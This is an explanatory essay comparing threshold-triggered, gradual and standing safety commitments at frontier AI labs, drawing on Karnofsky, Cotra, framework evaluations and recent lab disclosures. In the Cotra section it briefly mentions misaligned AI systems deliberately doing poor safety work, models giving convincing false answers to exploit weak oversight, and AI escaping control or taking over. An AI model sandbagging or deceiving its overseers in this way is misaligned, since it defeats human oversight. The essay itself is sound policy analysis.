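# Gradual versus Threshold-Triggered Safety Commitments at AI Labs

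## Two ways to promise future safety effort

Safety commitments at AI labs are public promises about how a company will handle severe risks from its own models, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over an AI system. They matter most at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. The first of these promises appeared in 2023, when models were too weak to pose most of these risks. The labs expected a later model to pose them but did not know which one or how soon, and they had to say in advance what they would do.

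A lab can promise to act when its tests show that a model is dangerous. It can also promise to increase its safety effort each year, so that much of the work is done before its models become dangerous. More recently, researchers have proposed a third option, a restriction that starts on a fixed date whether or not the lab's current model is dangerous.

### Triggers, ramps and standing limits

A trigger commitment takes effect when a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a stated level of dangerous ability. Many writers call it an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gave the usual form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the mitigations aren't ready in time, the lab delays deployment, development or both.

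In Karnofsky's worked example, a model crosses the threshold when its advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A lab with such a model may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. It must also protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who steals them can remove the safeguards. A lab that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor store it. Because tests of dangerous ability are approximate, the lab can leave a buffer by acting when results suggest that the threshold is near.

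A ramp commitment is a promise to raise a lab's safety share step by step, either on a schedule or as its AI systems become more capable. The safety share is the fraction of the lab's compute (the processing capacity used to train and run models) or of its labor, human and AI, that goes to safety work. The researcher Ajeya Cotra described the idea in an interview with 80,000 Hours, where she said she hoped labs would steadily increase the compute their AI systems spend on safety as those systems improve, so that the final increase need not be huge.

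A standing limit is a restriction that applies from a set date, whatever the current model can do. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed one for January 2027 that would cap capabilities research (work that makes models more capable rather than safer) at 15% of a lab's compute. Labs would disclose how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor would verify the figures.

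To write down the three rules, let s be the safety share, c the capability of the lab's best model on some index, c∗ the capability threshold, t the date, and r the share of compute that goes to capabilities research.

- Trigger: s = s₀ while c < c∗, and s = s₁ as soon as c ≥ c∗.
- Ramp: s = s₀ + a(c − c₀), or s = s₀ + b(t − t₀) if the lab ties the rise to the calendar. In both versions s rises to an agreed ceiling and stays there.
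- Standing limit: r ≤ r_max on every date from t₀ onward, at any value of c.

A hypothetical example shows how the first two differ in practice. Suppose two labs each spend 5% of their resources on safety today, when their models score 60 on the index. Both expect danger at 100 and plan to spend 30% by then. The lab with the trigger stays at 5% until its model scores 100, then has to move another 25% of its resources to safety at once. The lab with the ramp adds 0.625 percentage points for each point on the index, so it spends 17.5% at a score of 80 and just over 29% at 99.

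If both labs have misjudged the danger and it begins at 90, the trigger lab will have only 5% of its resources on safety when it arrives, while the ramp lab will have nearly 24%. The trigger lab does better if progress stalls at 95 and the danger never comes. It has lost only the cost of its tests, while the ramp lab has moved more than a fifth of its resources to safety unnecessarily.

The standing limit fixes r but leaves s open, so a lab could comply fully and still do little safety research. Compute that a lab takes away from capabilities research need not go to safety. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, capabilities research falls from 64% of a lab's compute to 19%, and most of the difference goes to serving customers, which rises from 19% to 51%. Other research, which includes safety research, and the classifiers that screen for misuse each rise from 4% to 11%.

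### Why most existing promises are triggers

Labs set out their promises in safety frameworks, which are published policies on severe risks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own. In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks by signing the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more have joined since. In December 2025 METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a framework. Nine of the frameworks contained capability thresholds, nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight contained conditions for halting development. By the summer of 2026 three large Chinese developers, DeepSeek,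 Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, had not published a framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu.

Triggers are common partly because the companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to define risk thresholds and explain how they would stay below them. In *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, the companies also "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes if-then commitments as a key part of the frameworks.

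In the same Seoul text, signatories also promise to "continually invest" in their ability to carry out the other commitments, but they don't specify an amount, share or schedule. A company could therefore claim to have kept this promise whether it spent slightly more on evaluations each year or the same amount every year.

### Shape and object

A typical trigger differs from a typical ramp in two respects, which arguments about them often confuse. One is the shape of the change, which can be abrupt or smooth. The other is the object of the promise, which can be either when a lab may train, deploy or use a model, or how it divides its resources. Each shape can go with each object, as these examples show.

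| | Permission to train, deploy or use | Division of resources |
|---|---|---|
| **Abrupt** | "If a model can guide a novice through making a weapon, we will not release it until our safeguards work." | "Once a model can do a researcher's job, 30% of our compute goes to safety." |
| **Smooth** | "Each new model waits before we use it internally, and the wait grows from 10 days to 90 as models improve." | "The safety share rises by three percentage points every year." |

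In published frameworks, AI labs mostly promise that crossing a set threshold will change whether they may train or deploy a model. For example, Meta's 2025 policy said the company would stop development if a model reached the critical level of risk and Meta could not mitigate it. This is a pause clause, which requires a lab to stop training or deployment when safeguards are not ready.

Smooth promises about permission exist mainly as proposals. The one in the table comes from a LessWrong post, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026). Before using a new model internally for anything except safety testing, a lab would file a digital fingerprint of it with an auditor and then wait a fixed period. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some faults, such as those that appear only over long tasks, take longer to find. The AI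 Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a related idea, in which labs could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The best model a lab could use for research would then keep improving, but always with a delay.

Promises about resources can also be abrupt. As Cotra understood the labs' plans, when AI becomes able to do AI research, they intend to redirect much of that AI labor to safety. The labs had put no figures on this shift when she spoke. Larsen and Dean's cap would also require an abrupt change in its first month for any lab that started far above 15%, although no test result would trigger the change.

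The distinction between shape and object matters because the main objections apply to one or the other. If large companies struggle to change course suddenly, that counts against both abrupt designs, including a promise to move 30% of compute on the day a threshold is crossed. If nobody can agree on what counts as safety research, that counts against both kinds of resource promise, but not against a wait that lengthens gradually. A failed pause clause is therefore not, by itself, evidence for gradually raising the safety share.

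The difference between gradual and threshold-triggered commitments is also a matter of degree. A lab can replace one threshold with several and tie a smaller change to each. If it divides the move from s₀ to s₁ evenly among n thresholds, each jump is (s₁ − s₀)/n, so a commitment with many thresholds is nearly gradual. Some frameworks have moved in this direction. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, uses four levels of safeguards, and the chipmaker NVIDIA uses five risk scores. Google DeepMind (2025) described safeguards that it applies before a model reaches its critical thresholds, and in April 2026 it added a lower set called tracked capability levels. Adding thresholds requires more testing, since each one needs a test that can tell one level from the next.

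A commitment to shift AI labor away from capabilities work becomes a pause at the extreme. Cotra pointed out that a full pause means putting 0% of AI labor into making AI more capable, that the default path puts in close to 100%, and that a lab or a government could choose any point in between. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) similarly distinguishes a pause, which halts progress and later resumes it, from pacing, which means choosing how fast development proceeds.

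### What makes a promise credible

All these designs require outsiders to rely now on what a company will do later, perhaps under quite different conditions. Such a promise is credible to the extent that the company will still have reason to keep it when the time comes, outsiders could detect a breach, and a breach would hurt the company.

Economists call the first difficulty time inconsistency, meaning that a promise worth making today may not be worth keeping tomorrow. Pause clauses are highly vulnerable to it because they require almost no sacrifice while models are weak, and the full sacrifice once a lab has a valuable new model and rivals close behind. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier labs, describes each company as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. The record so far fits that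 description. The Future of Life Institute lists four labs as having weakened or voided pledges to pause alone: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, which dropped its pause clause in February 2026. A ramp divides the sacrifice into many small steps, which makes each step easier to take but also easier to skip, since missing one looks minor. A standing limit requires the full sacrifice from the first day, so a company that means to avoid it has to reveal that early.

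Triggered commitments are hard to monitor because someone has to establish that a model has crossed the threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the labs' thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what the model can do, such as automating an attack on a reasonably well-defended target, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm one would expect from the model's help. The same model could cross the first and not the second, and an outsider would struggle to check either because companies often rely on their own private tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks more broadly and found many of their commitments too vague for anyone to determine whether a company had kept them. The median score was 18%, and a company that combined the best practices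 of all twelve would have scored 54%.

Once people agree on what to count, checking whether a lab has broken a promise about resources is a matter of arithmetic. Cotra doubted that they would agree, because an auditor would have to go from team to team and decide which projects were safety research. Checking a waiting period requires little more than a filing date and a reliable record of when the lab began to use the model.

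Until recently, a company that broke its safety commitments risked mainly its reputation. California's SB 53 changed that for the largest developers. The law prescribes no standards or methods, but it requires a company to follow its own published framework, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains. A company may still change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days. It therefore faces much smaller consequences for rewriting a promise beforehand than for breaking it. Rewriting is common. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

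## The case for capability triggers

Supporters of capability triggers mainly argue that triggers let a lab postpone burdensome safeguards until a model makes them necessary. A lab can adopt an easy safeguard as soon as a risk seems plausible, whatever its models can do. But other safeguards take years to develop or make a model much less useful, and a lab that applied them to every model would accept these drawbacks to guard against abilities its models do not have.

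Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, reserved triggers for safeguards that are hard to put in place. His examples were refusals that users cannot talk a model out of, security that stops determined thieves from stealing a model's weights, and a reliable way to detect or counter a model that seeks power for itself. In principle, he wrote, the expected damage such a safeguard prevents should outweigh its drawbacks, including the benefits people lose when a useful model arrives late.

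Few threats justify that expense. Karnofsky looked for those with a nontrivial chance of costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of costing it more than $10 billion. Fraud is a serious harm but can fall short of this standard. Criminals might profit from a new model at first, but banks would then spend more on detection, probably before the losses grew that large. Karnofsky's provisional list has six capabilities. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, and the other two are much cheaper mass persuasion and the automation of AI research.

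The same trigger can also appeal to people who disagree about when, or whether, dangerous models will arrive. Those who expect them soon get safeguards if the danger appears, while skeptics give up little beyond the cost of testing. Painter (2025), writing as METR's policy director, made this point in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, noting that if the skeptics are right, the policy never requires anything costly. The bargain depends on both sides trusting the tests, since false alarms would hurt skeptics and missed dangers would hurt everyone.

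A stated threshold also gives a lab something to prepare for. A lab that expects a dangerous model in two years can work out how many security engineers to hire now. Painter argued that executives otherwise see model development as essential to the company and safety as optional. With a threshold in place, they can see that unfinished safety work might someday delay their next model. He said he had seen such policies lead companies to hire more people for security and safety. Karnofsky's earlier Carnegie Endowment paper quoted Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to be ready for the company's next safety level.

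Both accounts come from organizations with a stake in the idea, and neither shows how many people the labs would have hired anyway. But if the effect is real, a trigger raises safety effort well before the threshold. The lab in the earlier example, which stays at 5% until its model scores 100, would then be unusually ill-prepared.

### From a warning test to a pause

Karnofsky's example of chemical and biological weapons shows how the parts of a trigger fit together. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and fewer still want to. A model that could replace an expert adviser would remove the expertise barrier for anyone able to use it.

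The lab first has to define the capability, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. He imagined a malicious person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. He suggested that a "substantial chance" of success could mean more than 10%.

Next the lab needs a test. The ideal one would recruit people who fit the description, give them basic equipment and the model, and see whether they could produce and release a weapon more often than a control group without the model. Since nobody can run that experiment, evaluators need substitutes:

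- Participants can attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous agent. This is informative but slow and expensive.
- A human expert can play the part of a future model and advise participants by chat. The transcripts show where novices most need help, and evaluators can turn them into automated questions.
- The model can answer questions about chemistry and biology. This is the cheapest method and was the most common when Karnofsky wrote.

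A model that fails easy test questions is probably far from the threshold, but good answers don't show whether a model is dangerous. Karnofsky therefore proposed also designing "limit evals," the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within about a year. In one such test, the model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. If the model succeeded, no practical test could show that it was still harmless, and the lab should act as though it had crossed the threshold.

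Any of these tests can mislead. Evaluators may underestimate a model if they prompt it badly or give it too few tools, and overestimate it if it memorized the answers during training. Karnofsky's buffer, or safety margin, guards against underestimates.

How large the margin must be depends on whether the lab will really pause. Suppose again that danger begins at 100 on a capability index. Let g be the number of points the lab's models gain each month, τ the months between tests, L the months it takes to finish the safeguards, and e the most by which a test can understate a model's ability. A lab that keeps developing while it builds the safeguards must start work by a measured score of

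100 − e − g(τ + L).

With g = 3, τ = 3, L = 4 and e = 5, that score is 74. Under the pause clause, a lab stops development while it finishes the safeguards. Its models do not improve during that time, so it can leave out L and wait until 100 − e − gτ, which is 86. If the lab sets its trigger at 86 but continues development, its models could reach 112 before the safeguards are ready.

The lab must then show that its safeguards work. For deployment, Karnofsky suggested a red team that attacks the safeguards and approves them only if it cannot get the dangerous advice. For security, he pointed to guidelines from the research organization RAND on protecting weights against different kinds of attacker. If the safeguards fall short, the pause clause applies. Even with good safeguards, the lab might have to withhold the weights of a model past the threshold, because publishing them carries the same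 risk as theft.

Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to be enough. He saw them as prototypes that companies would test for a year or two before standards bodies and then regulators adopted the parts that worked. He also warned that triggers might not be ready in time if AI advanced quickly, and that they suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

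### Was 2023 too early to pause?

Karnofsky defended the timing of triggers again in 2026, in an online debate about version 3 of Anthropic's policy. He had publicly supported that version's removal of the company's pause clause. He argued that, in hindsight, a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at about the point where Anthropic's original policy implied a pause should happen. In his view, the early pause would have done almost nothing to reduce catastrophic risk. It would also have prevented a good deal of useful alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, and delayed much else that the world needed to learn about AI safety.

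His opponent in the debate agreed that a short pause in 2023 would have achieved little by itself, but thought it would have made later pauses more likely. The opponent's larger complaint was that advocates had spent years on conditional promises instead of pressing for measures that slow AI immediately, such as legal liability for harm or moratoriums on new data centers.

Karnofsky replied that efforts to slow AI directly had gained even less ground. He thought that testing for dangerous abilities and adding matching safeguards had changed how companies behave, and he saw significant elements of this practice in California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. But he conceded that there was much less political will than he had hoped, and that some of the original hopes behind these policies now looked untenable.

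Karnofsky has the stronger argument on timing, because a pause is more useful when models are close to dangerous and researchers have capable systems to study. But his comparison assumes that the later pause takes place. If a lab has only a small chance of stopping at its threshold, an earlier pause that does happen may be more useful, even if it is badly timed. Karnofsky replies that a pause in 2023 was never achievable either, but this does not make a lab more likely to stop at its threshold.

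### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

A lab that stops alone risks losing ground to its rivals. One response is for several labs to adopt the same thresholds. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) described the plan as an agreement among labs, with safeguards required before each step up in capability.

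Under OpenAI's proposal, the limits would change as confidence in safety improved and as people's own abilities grew. At each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going further. The news site ai-today.org summarized the proposal in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor what a model is doing. It proposes using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to help decide when a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI also cited its own decision to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said hurt its competitive position.

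In Karnofsky's design, a lab applies safeguards when tests suggest a particular danger, such as help with a weapon. Under OpenAI's proposal, a general rise in ability would be enough to require proof of safety, even if nobody had identified a specific threat. That could catch dangers nobody thought to test for. Perplexity may also be easier to measure than the ability to guide a novice through a laboratory procedure. But perplexity doesn't measure whether people can monitor the model, so reviewers would have to judge that separately. Advocates of limits that apply now object to making the pace of development depend on such demonstrations of safety.

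OpenAI left the most important terms of its proposal open. It did not give a figure for the first threshold or specify what evidence would pass the monitoring check, who would review that evidence, or who could order a pause. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary that uses OpenAI's own title, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits." That criticism is too strong for triggers in general, because a condition can stop a lab for as long as the lab fails to meet it, but it is fair when nobody has set the condition's pass mark.

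### Why security thresholds are hard to write

The same difficulty appears in labs' more specific security promises. Painter, whose organization advises companies on their frameworks, said that companies typically match each dangerous capability to one of RAND's security levels. The lower levels correspond to ordinary commercial practice. Level 3 should keep out criminal hacking groups and other attackers without state backing, and higher levels are meant to keep out governments. Experts disagree about whether a company can keep a government out at all, or for how long.

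Stronger security requirements are especially hard for small companies to meet. Some labs reached the frontier with fewer than 30 employees. One person told Painter that meeting the requirements might mean halting all research and moving the entire team of 30 onto security. For such a lab, crossing a threshold would amount to a pause, even if its policy didn't mention one.

Companies also ask Painter whether the tests measure marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do. A model that explains a step in making a weapon adds little danger if an internet search gives the same explanation. They also want to know which tests can stand in for each capability. A company can easily state a threshold such as "helps a novice make a biological weapon", but it needs a named test and a score before it can tell its engineers when to act.

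The tests are becoming less useful as models improve. Labs had mostly argued that their models were safe because the models failed at dangerous tasks. By February 2025 Painter thought this argument was getting harder to make for almost every threat. METR had spent months designing AI research tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours. Models did about as well on them as people did after two hours, and Painter expected that models might soon master them. He suggested that future triggers might need other conditions, such as incident reports or measures of how much a lab uses AI in its own research. Labs would also need to show that their controls could contain a capable model, which is much harder than showing that the model is incapable.

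Automated AI research makes the problem worse. If a model can improve its successors without human help, a lab can no longer confidently say what its systems will be unable to do a few months later. Painter said companies rarely questioned the need for a threshold for automated research, because they could see that this capability undermined their assurances about every other danger.

Finally, a lab has to decide what to do if others have already crossed the threshold. The early proposals included an exception for a developer that believes risk is already intolerably high and that stopping would make matters worse. The developer could continue, but it would have to notify the authorities, press for government intervention, and tell its staff and the public that the danger was now real. Painter thought these duties needed much more detail. Without it, a company could invoke the exception and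 do little more than publish a statement.

### How firmly labs promise to stop

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the study of twelve companies introduced earlier, directly tests the written clauses. One of its 65 criteria is whether a company will halt if it cannot meet its own safety requirements. For full marks, a company must commit to pausing development or deployment until its controls are sufficient, describe how it would stop before the risk became unacceptable, and explain how it would withdraw a model already in use.

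The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each framework from 0% to 100% and gave less credit for "may" than for "will." One researcher made the initial assessment and two others checked the scores for consistency. The judgments remain partly subjective, and SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. No company scored above 50% for its promise to stop:

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI |
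| 25% | Amazon, G42, Magic, Microsoft, NVIDIA |
| 10% | Google DeepMind, Naver |
| 0% | Cohere |

Even the four highest scorers kept considerable discretion. OpenAI promised to halt development of a model with critical capabilities but did not say how it would withdraw one from use. Meta's promise covered only models that would "uniquely enable" a threat, so it might not apply if a rival's model could enable the same threat. xAI wrote that it "may" shut down a system if it judged the risks "material and unjustifiable." Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more capable models but used weaker language about deployment. Its score is based on the May 2025 version of its policy, and it has since removed the pause clause.

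Amazon's framework is an example of how a firm promise can cover too little. Amazon repeatedly says it will not deploy a model that crosses one of its thresholds without appropriate safeguards, but it does not promise to stop developing the model. Some passages refer only to public deployment, so it is unclear whether Amazon could use the model internally. This gap matters most for Amazon's threshold for AI that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of new models, because a company could use such a system for that purpose without releasing it.

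Other scores suggest that labs would often have trouble knowing when to stop. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for defining their capability thresholds in numbers. None scored above 10% for putting a number on how well its protections against misuse must work, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. Seven scored 10% or less for saying how often they would repeat their tests. Those seven have left τ in the formula above largely undefined, so an outsider cannot tell whether their safety margins are large enough.

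The study measures what companies wrote, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework. xAI shares the top score for its promise to stop, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a report on the model's safety tests, despite having committed to sharing such results. An earlier draft of its framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI published the final version in August without those thresholds.

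## The case for raising safety effort gradually

Ajeya Cotra's argument for gradual increases concerns how a lab divides its researchers and computers between making models safer and making them more capable. A pause clause specifies when a lab should stop, but not how to make this division. Cotra made the argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025, when she was a senior adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. She had led its grants for technical AI safety the year before.

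### Why the planned shift to safety may never happen

Cotra found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all publicly described a plan to use AI labor for safety. The plan matters most once AI can automate AI research, because a lab would then have a huge new supply of skilled labor. Cotra feared that the lab might have only about 12 months before AI became too powerful to control. She wanted labs to put as much of this labor as possible into protection during that time. AI systems could work on alignment, patch software flaws before attackers found them, and speed up defenses against new pathogens.

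The plan can fail in several ways. If AI went from useful to uncontrollable within days or weeks, nobody would have time to redirect anything. The first systems to automate AI research might also be bad at everything else, including safety research, or they might be misaligned and deliberately do poor safety work. Cotra took all of these possibilities seriously, but she thought the most likely failure was that the labs would make only a small part of the shift, or none of it.

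Cotra begins by noting that the labs have not said how large the shift would be. She imagined a lab with AI labor equal to 100,000 very capable people and guessed that, without firmer commitments, perhaps 100 of them would work on safety. That might exceed the lab's human safety staff, so the lab could say it had expanded its safety work. But it would be 0.1% of the new workforce, and most of the rest would be speeding up the progress that safety researchers have to keep up with.

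Competition makes a lab more likely to shift only a little of its effort to safety. The shift is due when AI labor has become extremely good at improving AI, which is also when a lab gives up the most by using that labor for safety instead. A leading lab that slowed down alone could lose its lead within months.

Large organizations also find sudden changes hard. Cotra said that any plan requiring a big corporation to change suddenly faces "big headwinds." Management researchers can test this claim. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that new projects take time to start. A company that had not planned ahead might still be debating the shift when the window closed.

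Cotra proposes raising safety effort gradually, which makes the last step smaller. Suppose the lab in her example wants 30,000 of its 100,000 AI workers on safety. If it starts with 100, it has to reassign 29,900 at once. If it has already raised the number to 25,000, it has to reassign 5,000, and it can add them to existing projects.

A gradual increase would also give the lab practice in checking safety research done by AI, which Cotra called a crucial problem. Checking everything slows the work down, but checking too little may give misaligned systems the power to take over. A lab that had used AI for safety research for two years would have some evidence about which results to trust, while a lab that waited would have to gather that evidence during the 12 months.

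Cotra suggested a similar approach for her employer, Open Philanthropy. More than 80% of its grant money paid human salaries, and she expected that most of the money might one day pay for AI instead. She proposed tracking the fraction spent on AI and checking whether it rose in line with what AI could do. Wiblin said that if he ran the foundation, he could imagine hesitating for a long time before committing billions of dollars at once. A lab would probably find the decision harder because, unlike a foundation, it may have a rival about to overtake it.

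The moment Cotra described may be close. In September 2026, Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much of the company's research its model, Claude, performs. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude leads a task when it does most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. It did none of the measured work entirely alone. Claude also did the rating, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. In November, AP (2026) reported that an independent group had found Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

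### The demand for one third

Cotra did not say how high the safety share should go. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) had earlier asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. *Science* published the paper in May 2024.

Bengio and colleagues estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. They mainly argued that making models larger would not by itself solve the outstanding problems. A more capable model can be better at exploiting weak oversight, for example by giving false answers that look convincing, and its inner workings are harder to interpret. These problems need dedicated research, which might not produce answers in time. They therefore wanted the work to start well before the largest risks appeared, and argued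 that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early.

One third is a fixed level, so a lab that accepted it would have to make the whole change immediately, against the same organizational resistance that Cotra described. But it would do so before AI could automate research, when the lab would give up less by moving people and computers away from capabilities work. A fixed level is also easier to explain than a schedule, though a lab that cannot reach one third this year would have no smaller target to meet.

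A figure published by Anthropic suggests how much further safety effort would have to rise. The company estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This is not directly comparable with the one-third proposal, which covers whole budgets, including salaries. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute doesn't measure total effort. The economist Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the estimate relies on best-effort labels for a single week.

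### What a usable ramp would state

A commitment such as "We will steadily increase our safety effort" is too vague to test. Cotra named three quantities she wants labs to report and hoped labs would raise safety effort "on some kind of schedule," but she did not specify one. The terms below extend her remarks but are not her proposal, and the numbers are hypothetical.

| Term | What the lab would state | Example |
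|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Separate safety shares for human staff, internal AI use and training effort | Safety's share of research hours, of compute for running AI inside the lab, and of compute for fine-tuning |
| Starting level | Each share today, measured over a typical period | 6% over the last three months |
| What moves it | The measure or date that makes the share rise | The percentage of AI research that AI leads |
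| Slope | How fast the share rises | 0.3 points for each point on that measure |
| Ceiling | Where the rise stops | 33% |
| Reporting | Who publishes the shares, how often, and who checks them | The lab publishes every three months, and outside evaluators check its records |

The lab needs to report safety's share of staff and of AI labor separately because a high share of one can hide a low share of the other. For example, a lab with 300 of its 1,000 researchers on safety might gain AI labor equal to 100,000 people and assign the equivalent of 100 to safety. Safety would still have 30% of the staff, but its share of all labor would have fallen to 0.4%. Training effort, the third quantity, affects what the AI workers can do. Cotra noted that models were much better at coding and machine learning than at work such as policy design. A lab that wants AI help with that kind of work may have to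 train models for it.

It is harder to decide whether to tie the increases to the calendar or to AI's progress. Suppose the example lab starts with a safety share of 6% when AI leads 1% of its research. If AI's share of the research rises to 26% in six months, as it did at Anthropic, the lab must raise its safety share to 13.5%. A calendar ramp of three points a year would have reached only 7.5% by then, and would need nine years to reach 33%. Tying the safety share to AI's progress therefore works better when progress is fast, but it can also bring back the problem Cotra wanted to avoid. If AI came to lead 91% of the research over the next six months, the lab would have to raise its safety share by another 19.5 points in the same period.

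A lab could reduce the problem by combining the two and following whichever requires more. If A is the percentage of research that AI leads, the safety share would be

s = min{s_max, max[s₀ + a(A − A₀), s₀ + b(t − t₀)]}.

The calendar part makes the share rise even when the lab's measure of AI progress is flat or inaccurate. With b set at nine points a year, the example lab would reach its ceiling within three years. If AI progress surged in the third year, most of the increase in the share would already have happened.

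Cotra wanted labs to publish their highest internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, about every three months, rather than only at product launches, because a model can be dangerous while only the lab uses it. The same schedule would suit safety shares. She preferred publication to confidential reports to a government agency, since agencies often lack technical staff and outside experts could help interpret the data. Labs might object that the numbers would help competitors. A third party could publish an industry average instead, but there are so few labs that outsiders might guess which figures belonged to which lab.

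She also wanted honest reports that did not create perverse incentives. A lab that gets credit for a high safety share has a reason to relabel ordinary work as safety, or to use compute on safety projects of little value. Outside checks may help prevent relabeling. Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and to have the evaluators monitor measures such as compute allocation.

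The AI Futures Project has proposed that regulators require something close to a gradual increase in safety effort. Companies would start by devoting at least 5% of their compute to safety research and publishing the results. Regulators would adjust the rules until the work seemed to be improving safety without advancing capabilities too much, and would then raise the minimum to perhaps 25%. Making the increase depend on whether the research is working protects against waste, but the minimum could stay at 5% for a long time if auditors could not agree on what the research had achieved.

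### Slowing AI by degrees

Cotra applied similar reasoning to the pace of AI development. Since labs can slow down without stopping, she thought it might often be worth letting capabilities rise a little further. A slightly better model might be much more useful for biodefense and still be controllable, especially if labs had steered its training in that direction.

She pictured many small pauses and redirections. Given a clear warning that vastly superhuman AI was a year off, she would want to stretch that year to ten or twenty. But she would not want the world to stop for ten years and then start again, because she thought "slowly inching our way up" was better than stopping and then jumping. The AI Futures Project has identified two ways that progress could build up during a pause. Companies might generate training data and save it for later, and human researchers would keep finding more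 efficient ways to run models. Labs could then use these gains all at once when the pause ended.

Karnofsky's opponent in the 2026 debate about Anthropic's policy wanted governments to slow AI incrementally too, until the slowdown amounted to a pause, so that they wouldn't have to coordinate a sudden stop. Besides passing liability laws, governments could tax AI chips or require extensive audits. They could judge each measure by how much it slowed capability growth now and how well it prepared them to slow growth further. Liability, for example, would raise the cost of AI development immediately, and would raise it more for later, more capable systems. The proposal is politically weak because Karnofsky's reply about the lack of progress on slowing AI applies to small steps as well as large ones.

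In September 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough. He argued that labs also had to improve their models more slowly, so that prevention had time to keep up.

Simple arithmetic supports him. If a lab that does only research raises its safety share from 5% to 30% of its compute, the share left for capabilities falls from 95% to 70%, a cut of about a quarter. Anthropic's spending on compute doubled roughly every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026, according to Gan. If the lab's total compute grows that fast, the amount used for capabilities will return to its previous level in under three months. A lab could therefore keep a promise to raise its safety share while its models improved faster every year.

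### Spending before anyone knows what works

A lab that raises the share of its resources spent on safety early may not have enough good projects to fund. Cotra's own views partly support this objection, since she expected AI help to be most valuable just before progress became extremely fast. Researchers who wait will have better tools and can study models closer to the dangerous ones.

But waiting has drawbacks too. Cotra noted that some protective work, such as stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment, takes a long time however good AI becomes. She thought people should consider specializing now in the tasks that would be hardest for AI later. The objection also applies less to a ramp, which starts small, than to an immediate move to one third. The AI Futures Project set its first minimum at 5% because it considered that level acceptable even if companies effectively spent all of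 it on capabilities.

Gan used a mathematical model to estimate how much committing too early adds to the risk of catastrophe. In the model, a regulator divides a lab's compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers before learning how productive safety research will be. Gan tried 13 assumptions about how that research works. In the ten where safety research did not also make models more capable, the catastrophe risk with the main budget was within 0.15 percentage points of the risk under the best division in hindsight. When safety research did advance capabilities, the gap was as large as 5.9 points.

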